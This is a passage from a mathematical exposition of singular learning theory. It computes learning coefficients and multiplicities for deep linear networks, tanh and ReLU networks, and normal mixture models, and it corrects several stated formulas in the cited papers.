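*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) misstates the rule for choosing ℓ. It requires S to be less than ℓ times the largest reduced width left out, whereas Aoyagi requires S to be less than ℓ times every reduced width left out. For widths 4, 5, 6 and 100 with r = 0, the looser condition allows both ℓ = 1, which gives λ = 10, and ℓ = 2, which gives the correct value, 9. The error does not affect the values in the paper's experiments, because the layers of each network all have equal width and so none is left out.

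For networks of width 2 with r = 0, the formula gives:

| Matrices L | Parameters | S | a | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 2 | 3/2 | 5 |

For three matrices, for example, ℓ = 3 and λ = 64/12 − 16/4 + 2/12 = 3/2.

The zero set again explains why λ stays the same. Making a product of 2 × 2 matrices zero takes the fewest conditions when two of them are singular and aligned, so that the second removes the only direction the first leaves. This takes three conditions, however many invertible matrices lie before, between or after the two, so a deeper network only adds more pairs to choose from.

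The same idea covers any network whose layers all have width H. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi turn the search for the smallest codimension into a minimisation over whole numbers. When the widths are equal and r = 0, it simplifies to

λ = ¼ × the smallest value of H² + e₁² + ⋯ + e_L²,

where e₁, …, e_L are non-negative whole numbers that add up to H. The minimum spreads H as evenly as possible over the L matrices. A single matrix has e₁ = H and λ = H²/2, as in ordinary regression. Once L is at least H, the best choice consists of H ones and otherwise zeros, so λ = H(H + 1)/4 at every greater depth. For width 100, λ falls from 5,000 with one matrix to 2,525 with 100 or more.

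Depth does change the multiplicity. In the networks of width 2 with L matrices, m = 2L − 3. For a million observations, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n is 20.7 for two matrices, 15.5 for three, 10.2 for four and −0.3 for six. The expected free energy penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence and can't be negative, so the bounded terms omitted from the expansion must matter at this sample size.

Lau and colleagues computed λ and the multiplicity m for randomly drawn deep linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths from 100 to 2,000, and most of them had m greater than 1. When every layer has width 1, the theorem gives λ = 1/2 and m = L, which matches the result of direct integration for a slope that is a product of L parameters.

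Aoyagi's 2025 paper also adds a bias vector to every layer. This raises λ by half the number of outputs and leaves m unchanged, however many hidden units there are. Together, the biases add one constant vector to the output, and the entries of that vector can replace the last layer's biases as coordinates. In the paper's formula, H⁽¹⁾ is the number of outputs. The paper has one sentence where H⁽¹⁾ is the number of inputs, but this contradicts the definitions of the matrices and the noise.

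### Rank patterns

The local values for two layers depended only on the ranks of A and B. For deeper networks, we also need the ranks of partial products. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi define the rank pattern of a parameter as the list of all the ranks

r_ij = rank of W_j ⋯ W_(i+1), for 0 ≤ i < j ≤ L,

together with the widths r_ii = H_i. Two parameters have the same rank pattern exactly when a change of basis in each layer turns one into the other. Such a change alters the loss by at most constant factors once the true matrix has been transformed in the same way. All parameters with the same rank pattern therefore have the same local λ, and a given network has only finitely many local values.

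In *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya call the resulting division of the true parameters the rank stratification. Each part is a manifold, although the whole set usually isn't.

To find the codimension of a part, choose bases in which every matrix sends each basis vector either to a basis vector of the next layer or to zero, and never sends two to the same one. Following the vectors through the network produces chains. Each chain starts in some layer i, where nothing from the previous layer maps to it, and ends in some layer j, after which the next matrix sends it to zero. With layers numbered from 0 to L, the number of chains from i to j is

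(r_ij − r_(i−1,j)) − (r_(i,j+1) − r_(i−1,j+1)),

where any rank with an index outside the network counts as zero. The first bracket counts the chains that start in layer i and reach layer j, and the second counts those that continue to layer j + 1.

The codimension of the set of parameters with this pattern is the number of ordered pairs of chains in which the second chain:

- starts later than the first;
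- starts no more than one layer after the first ends;
- ends later than the first.

For two 2 × 2 matrices of rank 1 with BA = 0, the chains are 0–0, 0–1, 1–2 and 2–2. Three pairs qualify: 0–0 with 1–2, 0–1 with 1–2, and 0–1 with 2–2, so the codimension is 3, as before. When A = 0 and B is invertible, the chains are two copies each of 0–0 and 1–2. Each 0–0 chain forms a qualifying pair with each 1–2 chain, so the codimension is 4.

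A true parameter can touch several parts. It touches a part exactly when every rank in that part's pattern is at least the corresponding rank at the parameter. For networks of equal width H, Hitchcock and Hoogland's formula for the local coefficient takes the smallest codimension among the patterns that meet this condition and have the true rank r for the full product, adds r(2H − r) for fixing the true matrix, and halves the result. At the origin of the 2 × 2 network with r = 0, the smallest codimension is 3, so the coefficient is 3/2. Where A = 0 and B is invertible, no larger pattern has BA = 0, so the smallest codimension is 4 and the coefficient is 2.

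The formula gives exact local values for benchmarking samplers, but the search through patterns takes a lot of computation for large networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland use it for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. For larger ones, they choose parameters where the local value is known to equal the global value. In a network whose layers all have the same width, one such parameter has r ones on the diagonal of every matrix and zeros elsewhere.

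These parameters do not always have a multiplicity greater than 1, contrary to what Hitchcock and Hoogland state. When L divides H − r, Aoyagi's formula gives m = 1, as it does for the 2 × 2 network with r = 0.

### Half the codimension

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi set out to understand Aoyagi's formula, which they found complicated. They computed the codimension of the set of true parameters separately, compared the two formulas and found that

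λ = ½ × the codimension of the set of true parameters.

If the set has pieces of different dimensions, its codimension is that of the largest piece.

They also found that the order of the widths does not affect λ when r = 0. A network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has ten parameters, and its zero set has three pieces. A network with widths 2, 3 and 2 has twelve parameters, and its zero set has two pieces. Both sets have codimension 4, so λ is 2 for both networks.

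Their formula for the multiplicity omits the final + 1 in Aoyagi's. It therefore gives m = 0 for the 2 × 2 network with r = 0, which is impossible because a pole has order at least 1, and m = 1 instead of 2 for the regression with slope ab. They remark that the multiplicity has no simple relationship to the number of largest pieces of the zero set. With the + 1 restored, the multiplicity equals that number for up to three matrices, but the two can differ for four or more. The network of four 2 × 2 matrices has m = 5, but its zero set has six largest pieces, one for each pair of matrices.

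Their theorem concerns the global coefficient. They expect the same relation to hold locally, with the codimension of the largest piece through each point, but leave the proof for later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local relation as a theorem for equal widths. The blow-up argument above proves the local relation for two matrices of any size, because near any true parameter it splits the loss into squares and a smaller product of two matrices that are both close to zero.

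For a general loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. Near a smooth point of a set of codimension c, we can choose coordinates in which all but c are free, so λ is at most c/2. λ is less than c/2 if K grows more slowly than a square in some direction away from the set. For example, the normal model with mean w³ and true mean 0 has c = 1 and λ = 1/6. The cusp loss also has c = 1, but its λ is 5/12.

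Kurumadani's formula for smooth points makes the gap explicit. Let k be the rank of the Fisher matrix, and let q be the lowest order at which the remaining c − k directions change the log-likelihood ratio. Under conditions that rule out cancellation between these directions and the first k,

λ = k/2 + (c − k)/(2q).

This equals c/2 only when k = c, because q is at least 2 if any directions remain. In a deep linear network, k must equal c at typical points of the largest piece. Otherwise the local coefficient there would be at most (c + k)/4, which is below the proven global value of c/2.

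### How typical the family is

We can find the global learning coefficient of any deep linear network without singular learning theory by halving the rank of the Hessian at a typical point of the largest piece. An estimator that only counts curved directions would therefore pass a test at such points, but it would fail on the cubic normal model, where it would return 0 instead of 1/6. The origin is a harder test when r = 0, because the Hessian of a network with two or more layers is zero there.

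Since codimensions are whole numbers, λ is always a multiple of 1/2 in this family. A deep linear network can't have a coefficient of 1/4, 3/4 or 5/12, all of which have appeared in models with only two or three parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe these networks as "mildly singular", and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that results on them may not apply to models with other kinds of degeneracy.

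A method that measures one direction at a time can fail even at mild singularities. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) tests such a method on networks whose layers all have width 1. If all L weights shrink towards zero together, K falls like the 2L-th power of their size, so this direction alone would suggest a coefficient of 1/(2L). The method recovers the correct value, 1/2, by grouping directions. It fails on wider networks because the pieces of the zero set cross along combinations of many weights instead of along coordinate axes.

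## Small tanh networks

No deep linear network has a learning coefficient of 2/3 or 5/4, but small networks with tanh units have both. The networks here have one hidden layer and no biases. With one input and one output, the function is

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + ⋯ + a_H tanh(b_Hx),

and the data are f(x) plus standard normal noise. The inputs have a positive density on a bounded interval around zero.

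### One unit

Let f(x) = a tanh(bx), with true function zero. The Taylor series is

a tanh(bx) = abx − ab³x³/3 + ⋯.

For bounded b and x, the ratio of tanh(bx) to bx stays between two positive constants, so K lies between two positive multiples of a²b². Since a²b² is the loss of the regression with slope ab, λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### Two units

With two units, the coefficients of the series contain the sums

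g₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, g₃ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³, g₅ = a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵,

and so on. Only g₁ and g₃ matter, because

g₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)g₃ − b₁²b₂²g₁,

and the same rule produces every later sum from the two before it. We can therefore write f as g₁ times a function close to x, plus g₃ times a function close to −x³/3, when b₁ and b₂ are small. These two functions are linearly independent, so K is comparable to g₁² + g₃².

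The Newton polyhedron in these coordinates gives only λ ≤ 1, because a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ can cancel. We first simplify the generators. Subtracting b₁²g₁ from g₃ leaves a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²), so the ideal is generated by

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²).

Now blow up b₁ = b₂ = 0. In the chart b₁ = s, b₂ = sv, the Jacobian is s and the generators become

s(a₁ + a₂v) and s³a₂v(v² − 1).

We replace the coordinate a₁ with u = a₁ + a₂v. Where v is not 0, 1 or −1, the factor v(v² − 1) is nonzero, so we can drop it. That leaves the monomials su and s³a₂, for which the Newton polyhedron gives the exact learning coefficient.

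The deciding weights are 1 for s, 2 for u and 0 for a₂. Both monomials then have order 3, so K has order 6. The weights sum to 3 and the Jacobian adds 1, so the candidate is 4/6 = 2/3. The polyhedron gives the same value. The exponents of K in (s, u, a₂) are (2, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2), and the ray (2t, t, t) enters the polyhedron at t = 3/2, the reciprocal of 2/3.

At v = 0, 1 and −1, one of the factors v, v − 1 and v + 1 in s³a₂v(v² − 1) becomes an extra coordinate. Giving this coordinate weight 0 leaves the candidate at 2/3, and no other choice of weights gives a smaller value. The chart b₁ = sv, b₂ = s is the same with the units exchanged, so the origin has λ = 2/3 and m = 1. Because both generators are homogeneous, no other true parameter has a smaller coefficient.

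A shorter calculation checks the value at a different true parameter, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2, b₁ = b₂ = 0. Near this point, g₁ can replace b₁ as a coordinate. With the output weights fixed at these values, setting g₁ = 0 gives b₁ = −2b₂, so g₃ = −8b₂³ + 2b₂³ = −6b₂³. Varying the output weights slightly changes only the factor −6, so K is comparable to g₁² + b₂⁶ and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

As in linear networks, setting one layer to zero and drawing the other at random can give an exceptional point. With zero output weights and random input weights, the functions tanh(b₁x) and tanh(b₂x) are linearly independent, so K is comparable to a₁² + a₂² and the local coefficient is 1.

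### Any number of units

Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of H units in 2005. For one input, one output and true function zero,

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2), where i is the whole part of √H.

The multiplicity is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

| Units H | λ | m | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
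| 9 | 3/2 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

At perfect squares λ is exactly √H/2, and between them it rises in a straight line.

We can find the formula by estimating the volume of one region where K ≤ ε. If every input weight has size at most s, the sums g₁, g₃, g₅, … have sizes of about s, s³, s⁵, …, and each must be no larger than about √ε. If we choose s so that s^(2i+1) = √ε, the sums from g_(2i+1) onwards are already small enough, so only the first i sums restrict the output weights.

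The input weights take up a volume of about s^H. Restricting g₁ from size s to size s^(2i+1) keeps a fraction s^(2i) of the output weights, restricting g₃ keeps a fraction s^(2i−2), and so on down to s². These exponents add up to i² + i, so the region has volume

s^(H + i² + i) = ε^((H + i² + i)/(4i + 2)).

This proves that λ is at most (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2) for every i from 0 to H. From i − 1 to i, the bound falls when i² < H, stays the same when i² = H, and rises when i² > H, so it is smallest when i is the integer part of √H. When H is a perfect square, i = √H − 1 gives the same bound as i = √H, and this tie produces the logarithm. Proving that no other region has a larger volume requires the recursive blow-ups in the published proof.

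The region also shows how small ε has to be. With 100 units, i = 10 and s = ε^(1/42), so ε must be about 10⁻⁴² for the input weights to be as small as 0.1. The value 5 is correct as a limit, but it is of little use for describing a network of 100 units at any sample size a person could collect.

### Vandermonde matrix type singularities

A Vandermonde matrix has rows of the form 1, b, b², b³, …. The sums g₁, g₃, g₅, … are the entries of the product of a row of output weights and a matrix whose rows are bⱼ, bⱼ³, bⱼ⁵, …. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, studies all losses of this kind, with any starting power and any fixed step between powers. For tanh networks, the powers start at 1 and increase by 2. Normal mixtures lead to the same kind of loss, with powers that increase by 1.

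The main step in Aoyagi's proof extends the simplification we used for two units. It replaces the columns of powers with columns of products such as bⱼ(bⱼ² − b₁²)(bⱼ² − b₂²), so that each column has one more zero at the top than the one before.

For one input, the theorem covers any number of outputs M. When the true function is zero, it gives

λ = (H + M(i² + i))/(4i + 2), where i is the whole part of √(H/M).

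Each order in the Taylor series now imposes M conditions instead of one. If there are more outputs than hidden units, then i = 0 and λ = H/2.

Aoyagi also shows that the local coefficient is a sum over groups of hidden units. Units belong to the same group if their input weights approach the same value, up to sign, since tanh is odd. Units whose input weights approach zero form their own group. The groups contribute separately because tanh functions with different input weights are linearly independent.

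*Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) adds a rule for the multiplicity m, which increases by 1 for every group in which two candidates tie. The rule reproduces m = 2 when the true function is zero and the number of hidden units is a perfect square. As printed, it counts too many ties when a group around a true unit contains only one unit. For example, a one-unit network with a nonzero true function is regular near each true parameter, so m = 1, but the rule gives a larger number.

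### One true unit and two in the model

Let the true function be a* tanh(b*x), with a* and b* both nonzero, and let the model have two units. The model can represent the true function either by switching one unit off or by duplicating the true unit and splitting the output weight between the copies.

**The unit switched off.** Take the true parameter a₁ = a*, b₁ = b*, a₂ = b₂ = 0. Small changes in a₁ and b₁ add multiples of tanh(b*x) and x tanh′(b*x) to the function, where tanh′ is the derivative of tanh. The spare unit adds a₂b₂x to leading order. The three functions are linearly independent, so K is comparable to

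(a₁ − a*)² + (b₁ − b*)² + a₂²b₂².

Each term contributes 1/2, which gives a local coefficient of 3/2 with m = 2.

If a₂ = 0 and b₂ is not 0, b* or −b*, the last term becomes a₂². The coefficient is still 3/2, with m = 1.

**The unit duplicated.** Now take b₁ = b₂ = b* and a₁ + a₂ = a*. Write b₁ = b* + δ₁ and b₂ = b* + δ₂, and expand both units around b*x. The coefficients are, up to constants,

a₁ + a₂ − a*, q₁ = a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂, q₂ = a₁δ₁² + a₂δ₂²,

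followed by sums with higher powers of δ₁ and δ₂. As in the earlier calculation, those higher sums are combinations of q₁ and q₂. We can simplify q₂ with the identity

q₂ = (δ₁ + δ₂)q₁ − (a₁ + a₂)δ₁δ₂.

Since a₁ + a₂ is close to a*, which is not zero, δ₁δ₂ can replace q₂ as a generator. At least one of the output weights is nonzero, say a₁, so q₁ can replace δ₁ as a coordinate. Substituting δ₁ = (q₁ − a₂δ₂)/a₁ into δ₁δ₂ leaves a multiple of q₁ plus a multiple of a₂δ₂². The ideal is therefore generated by

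a₁ + a₂ − a*, q₁ and a₂δ₂².

If a₂ is nonzero, K is comparable to a sum of two squares and δ₂⁴, so the local coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. If a₂ = 0, the last term is a₂²δ₂⁴, whose coefficient is also 1/4. So every duplicated parameter has a local coefficient of 5/4 and m = 1.

The quartic term comes from moving the two input weights in opposite directions while keeping their weighted average at b*. The changes in the two units cancel to first order, so f changes only to second order and K only to fourth order. A switched-off unit with nonzero b₂ has no such direction, since changing a₂ changes f to first order.

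Aoyagi's theorem gives the same two values. The global coefficient is 5/4, compared with 1 for a one-unit network and 2 for a regular model with four parameters.

The posterior therefore favours duplicated units over switched-off ones in the limit, but this preference grows slowly. The posterior weight is proportional to n^(−5/4) near duplicated units and to n^(−3/2) log n near switched-off units. The ratio, n^(1/4)/log n, is only about 2.3 for a million observations, so constant factors, which λ and m do not determine, could easily reverse the preference at that sample size.

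### Kurumadani's bound as a shopping problem

Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (March 2026) gives an upper bound that covers both uses of the spare unit. The bound applies to networks with any number of inputs, outputs and hidden units, and to many activation functions besides tanh.

The proof separates the parameters near a chosen true parameter into three kinds. The first kind consists of r parameters that change the distribution to first order in independent ways, so the Fisher matrix has rank r and they contribute r/2 to λ. The other two kinds are the output weights and the input weights of the spare units. The proof then sorts the spare units' effect on the log-likelihood ratio by its lowest power in the input weights, measured from their values at the true parameter.

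Kurumadani describes the resulting formula as a purchase from a store:

- Each shelf holds the terms with one particular lowest power, and that power is the price of an item.
- The number of items on the shelf is the number of linearly independent random variables that come with those terms.
- The budget is the number of spare input weights.
- The buyer wants at most as many items as there are spare output weights.

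The buyer starts with the cheapest shelf and may buy a fraction of an item. If the buyer ends up with P items, then

λ(w*) ≤ (r + P)/2.

Suppose shelf j has price cⱼ and tⱼ items. If the budget covers the first k shelves and runs out on the next one, then

P = t₁ + ⋯ + t_k + (budget − c₁t₁ − ⋯ − c_kt_k)/c_(k+1).

The volume estimate for H units gives the same formula. All the spare input weights shrink together until the terms on shelf k + 1 are negligible, and the output weights cancel the terms on the lower shelves.

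For a tanh network with one input, one output, H hidden units and true function zero, λ ≤ P/2, where P is the maximum of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … subject to x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + … ≤ H and every xₙ between 0 and 1. With two hidden units, the maximum is at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1/3, so P = 4/3 and λ ≤ 2/3. The first i odd numbers add up to i², so when H = i² the first i variables equal 1 and P = i, which is why λ is √H/2 at perfect squares.

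When the truth has one unit and the model has two, r = 2. If the spare unit is switched off, its lowest-order new effect is first order, so it contributes 1 and the bound is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. If the spare unit duplicates the original and there is one output, its new effects have orders 2, 3, 4, …. None is first order, because a first-order change in the copy's input weight has the same effect as changing the original's. The lowest order is therefore 2, so the spare unit contributes 1/2 and the bound is (2 + 1/2)/2 = 5/4.

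### When the bound is exact

Whether the bound is exact depends on the rank of a matrix containing the derivatives of the lowest-order parts of the required terms with respect to the spare output weights. If this matrix has the required rank for every nonzero choice of the spare input weights, the multiplicity is 2 when the budget runs out exactly at the end of a shelf the buyer needs, and 1 otherwise.

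With one spare unit, one input and one output, the matrix is a single number. Up to a constant factor, and when the true unit's output weight is a*, this number is b₂ for the switched-off unit and δ₂² for the duplicated one. Each is zero only when the input weight is zero, so the learning coefficients 3/2 and 5/4 are exact, with multiplicities 2 and 1 respectively.

The condition already fails for two spare units near zero. The matrix has rows (b₁, b₁³) and (b₂, b₂³), and its determinant b₁b₂(b₂² − b₁²) vanishes when either weight is zero or when b₂ = ±b₁. In the blow-up for two units, these cases correspond to v = 0 or v = ±1 in one of the charts. Checking them separately proves that the bound of 2/3 is an equality.

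The bound still matches the exact values for tanh networks with one input, although the rank condition usually fails.

### Several spare units

Aoyagi's theorem covers models with more spare units. The table gives the local coefficients for one true tanh unit, one input and one output, both when all the spares are switched off and when all are copies of the true unit.

| Spare units | All switched off | All duplicated | Half the number of parameters |
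|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 3 |
| 3 | 11/6 | 5/3 | 4 |
| 9 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 19/6 | 17 |

Duplicating gives a smaller λ than switching off for up to eight spare units, the two tie at nine, and switching off gives the smaller λ from ten onwards. The first item uses 2 of the budget for duplicated units and 1 for switched-off units, which keeps P smaller for duplicated units when the budget is small. Each later item uses 1 more than the one before for duplicated units, but 2 more for switched-off units. A large budget therefore covers more items for duplicated units, which makes their λ larger.

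With two spare units, switching one off and duplicating the other gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 7/4, which is larger than either entry in the table. Each further unit put to the same use adds no more than the one before, so the minimum always comes from using all the spare units the same way.

Kurumadani uses explicit blow-ups to compute the local learning coefficient when three spare units are switched off. The charts give candidate values of 5/2, 2, 11/6, 15/8 and 19/10, and the smallest is the coefficient. It comes from a chart where K vanishes to order 6 and the Jacobian to order 10, which gives (10 + 1)/6 = 11/6. This local value is correct at that parameter, but the global value is 5/3, which is smaller and comes from duplicating all three units instead of switching them off.

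Kurumadani states that, with two outputs, duplicating does at least as well only up to four spare units. But the formula gives equal values for five to eight, so the limit should be eight.

### Other activation functions

The bound requires an activation function that is analytic and zero at zero. The prices at a switched-off unit are the orders of its nonzero derivatives at zero. For one input, one output, four hidden units and true function zero, the results are:

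| Activation function | Prices | λ |
|---|---|---|
| eˣ − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 7/6 |
| Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | at most 9/8 |
| tanh, sine, arctangent | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1 |
| x (a linear network) | 1 only | 1/2 |

Aoyagi's theorem confirms the values for eˣ − 1 and the tanh group, because the exponents in their Taylor series at 0 increase in equal steps. The exponents for swish increase in unequal steps, so its value is only a bound. The function xΦ(x), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, has the same exponents as swish.

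These differences also affect which use of spare units gives the smaller bound. For eˣ − 1, duplicating is never worse, because its values 2, 3, 4, … are always above 1, 2, 3, …. For swish with one output, duplicating is at least as good for up to 17 spare units.

Kurumadani covers true networks with any number of hidden units below H when the activation function is not a polynomial. For nonlinear polynomial activations, the result covers only the case where the true function is zero.

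The inputs must also be varied enough to tell the terms apart. A positive density near zero is sufficient if the true units have nonzero input weights, no two of them equal up to sign. Discrete inputs can change λ. If x takes only the values 1 and −1, an odd function is determined by its value at 1. For two tanh units and true function zero, K is then proportional to

(a₁ tanh b₁ + a₂ tanh b₂)²,

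and λ falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

### Where the bound is loose

With two or more inputs, the upper bound on the learning coefficient can be well above the true value. For a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, where d is at least 2 and the true matrix is zero, the bound is d²/2. The exact coefficient is 3d²/8 if d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 if d is odd, so for large d the bound is about a third too high.

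The gap exists because the rank condition fails wherever the matrix of input weights has less than full rank, and the exact minimum for even d comes from matrices of rank d/2.

For tanh networks with several inputs, few exact values are known. Aoyagi mentions results for any number of inputs and outputs, but only for at most two hidden units. In a 2010 paper, Aoyagi proves upper bounds for larger networks and conjectures that they are exact. With two inputs, one output and a true function of zero, the bound is H/2.

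Kurumadani's rule disproves this conjecture at H = 5. The total is limited to 10. Each of the two inputs uses 1, and each of their four cubic monomials uses 3. Including both inputs leaves 8, enough for 8/3 cubic monomials. Thus P = 2 + 8/3 = 14/3 and λ ≤ 7/3, which is less than 5/2.

A volume estimate confirms this. Restricting ten input weights to size ε^(1/6) contributes a factor of ε^(10/6), and the two conditions on the linear terms contribute ε^(1/3) each, so the volume scales as ε^(7/3).

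### ReLU units

ReLU units output max(0, t), which is not analytic, so none of these tanh results apply to them. Aoyagi's 2025 paper treats them by dividing the inputs into regions where the same units are active, so the network is linear within each region. For one hidden layer with biases, its theorem gives λ as a sum of reduced-rank regression coefficients, one for each group of hidden units. The multiplicities combine by the usual sum rule.

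Units that never fire add nothing. In Aoyagi's example, both inputs are positive and the true function is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The argument of the second term is always negative, so small changes to that unit's four parameters have no effect. The active unit's function depends on its four parameters only through three products: its output weight times each of its two input weights and its bias. If the inputs cover part of the region where x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2, the local coefficient is 3/2, whereas counting all eight parameters would give 4.

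The formula in the first version of the paper gives 1 for this example because it counts the bias as an extra hidden unit. Counting the bias as an extra input that always equals 1 gives the correct value.

The division into regions causes another difficulty, because the boundaries move with the parameters. Suppose the true function is max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and two units share it equally:

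½ max(0, x − δ) + ½ max(0, x + δ).

This agrees with the true function except when |x| < δ, where the difference is at most δ/2 and its square integrates to δ³/6. K therefore grows like δ³, even though the linear functions on either side match exactly. Comparing only those linear functions gives a local coefficient of 1, but the cubic direction adds 1/3, so the correct value is 4/3.

If the second unit is switched off by a sufficiently negative bias, λ stays at 1, the coefficient of a network with only the true unit. With tanh units, adding a spare unit raises the global coefficient from 1 to 5/4.

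## Mixture models and factor analysis

Like a spare tanh unit, a spare component in a mixture model can have weight zero or copy another component. The same calculations therefore give exact learning coefficients for mixtures, but they must also account for the fact that mixing weights can't be negative.

### A normal mixture with a free weight

Let N(b, 1) be the normal density with mean b and variance 1, and consider the model

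p(x|a, b) = (1 − a) N(0, 1) + a N(b, 1),

with a between 0 and 1 and b between −1 and 1. Let the truth q be N(0, 1). The true parameters are then a = 0 with any b, and b = 0 with any a.

K has no closed form here, and Lin's comparison with a sum of squares applies only to variables with finitely many outcomes. But p − q = a(N(b, 1) − N(0, 1)), and standard inequalities then give bounds on K.

- **From below.** Pinsker's inequality puts K at or above half the square of ∫|p − q|. This integral is at least 0.76a|b|, so K is at least 0.28a²b².
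- **From above, for a up to 1/2.** K is at most ∫(p − q)²/p. Since p is at least q/2, this is at most 2a²(e^(b²) − 1), which is below 3.5a²b².
- **From above, for a of 1/2 or more.** For fixed b, K is a convex function of a that rises from 0 at a = 0 to b²/2 at a = 1. It is therefore at most ab²/2, which is at most a²b².

K is thus comparable on the whole rectangle to a²b², the loss of the regression with slope ab, for which λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

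The true parameters with a = 0 lie on the edge of the rectangle. We can't extend the model past this edge, because a negative a would make p negative wherever bx is large. Results for interior points therefore don't apply there, but λ = 1/2 and m = 2 are still correct, because the region a|b| ≤ √ε has exactly half the area it would have if a ran from −1 to 1.

If the true distribution is a genuine mixture, with 0 < a < 1 and b ≠ 0, only one parameter produces it. The model is regular at that parameter, so λ = 1.

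### A fixed weight and two free means

Now fix the mixing weight at some t between 0 and 1 and let both means vary:

p(x|b₁, b₂) = (1 − t) N(b₁, 1) + t N(b₂, 1).

The truth is again N(0, 1). The ratio of N(b, 1) to N(0, 1) is

e^(bx − b²/2) = 1 + bx + ½b²(x² − 1) + ⋯,

so the ratio p/q has the expansion

1 + [(1 − t)b₁ + tb₂] x + ½[(1 − t)b₁² + tb₂²] (x² − 1) + ⋯.

The functions x and x² − 1 are linearly independent, so both square brackets must vanish at a true parameter. We use the overall mean u = (1 − t)b₁ + tb₂ and the gap v = b₂ − b₁ as coordinates. The first bracket is u and the second is u² + t(1 − t)v². Every later coefficient is a combination of u and v², because it has degree three or more in u and v. The ideal is therefore generated by

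u and v².

K is comparable to u² + v⁴, so the sum rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 with m = 1. The only true parameter is b₁ = b₂ = 0, so this λ is also the global value.

The quartic term arises because moving the two means apart, while holding their weighted average at 0, changes the variance by t(1 − t)v², which is second order in v. The duplicated tanh unit had a quartic direction for the same reason. For equal weights, K is about u²/2 + v⁴/64, so two components whose means differ by 0.4 give a K of about 0.0004. It takes thousands of observations to tell such a mixture from a single normal distribution.

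In the original coordinates, the Newton polyhedron recipe would give 1 instead of 3/4, because b₁ and b₂ can cancel in the first bracket.

### Semi-regular models

*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* turns this calculation into a general formula. The paper calls a model semi-regular at a true parameter if the Fisher matrix there has rank r greater than zero. The method works with the log-likelihood ratio instead of K:

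1. Expand log[q(x)/p(x|w)] in powers of the d parameters, measured from the true parameter. The coefficients depend on the data point x, so they are random variables.
2. Choose r parameters whose first-order coefficients are linearly independent.
3. Change coordinates so that the other d − r parameters have no first-order terms. Then remove their higher-order terms in the same way, for as long as the coefficients are combinations of the r first-order ones.
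4. Let s be the order at which this first becomes impossible.

Suppose that the order-s term is linearly independent of the first-order coefficients for every nonzero choice of the d − r parameters. Then K is comparable to the sum of the squares of the first r parameters plus the 2s-th power of the length of the rest, and

λ = r/2 + (d − r)/(2s), with m = 1.

This is the formula for smooth points applied to an isolated true parameter. It can be used without expanding K. The paper proves that the leading part of K is half the mean square of the first-order and order-s terms together, so checking linear independence is enough.

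In the mixture with fixed weight, both means have first-order coefficients proportional to x, so r = 1. After changing variables to u and v, the lowest-order term in v alone is proportional to v²(x² − 1), so s = 2. With d = 2, the formula gives a learning coefficient of 3/4, as before.

The paper's own example uses coins. Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. Both coins are in fact fair. If θ₁ is the sum of the two coins' deviations from 1/2 and θ₂ is the second coin's deviation, then

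K = θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ + 8θ₁²θ₂² − 16θ₁θ₂³ + ⋯.

Two blow-ups bring K to normal crossing form. On the curve that determines λ, K vanishes to order 4 and the Jacobian to order 2, so λ = (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. If each coin were tossed only once, the distribution of the data would depend only on the average of the two coins' heads probabilities. K would then be comparable to θ₁², and λ would fall to 1/2.

For two parameters, the formula gives only 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, down to 1/2 when the second parameter has no effect at any order. A smaller value, such as the cusp's 5/12, requires a true parameter where the Fisher matrix is zero. The mixture with a free weight also has a zero Fisher matrix at a = b = 0, so the method doesn't cover that point.

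### More components

With H components and fixed positive weights, the paper finds

λ = (H + 1)/4.

One direction, the overall mean, contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. The other H − 1 directions each contribute 1/4, and they spread the means apart, which increases the variance. The total, (H + 1)/4, equals the general upper bound (d + r)/4 with d = H and r = 1.

The paper proves this for binomial components with at least two trials and notes that the argument extends to other families, including Poisson distributions. The argument requires that a mixture equal a single component only when all the component parameters coincide, and that the first and second derivatives of the component's density be linearly independent. Normal distributions with variance 1 meet both conditions.

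For normal components, freeing the weights doesn't change the value. Suppose component 1 has positive weight and mean 0 at the true parameter, and let u be the overall mean. K is then comparable to

u² + (a₂b₂² + ⋯ + a_Hb_H²)²,

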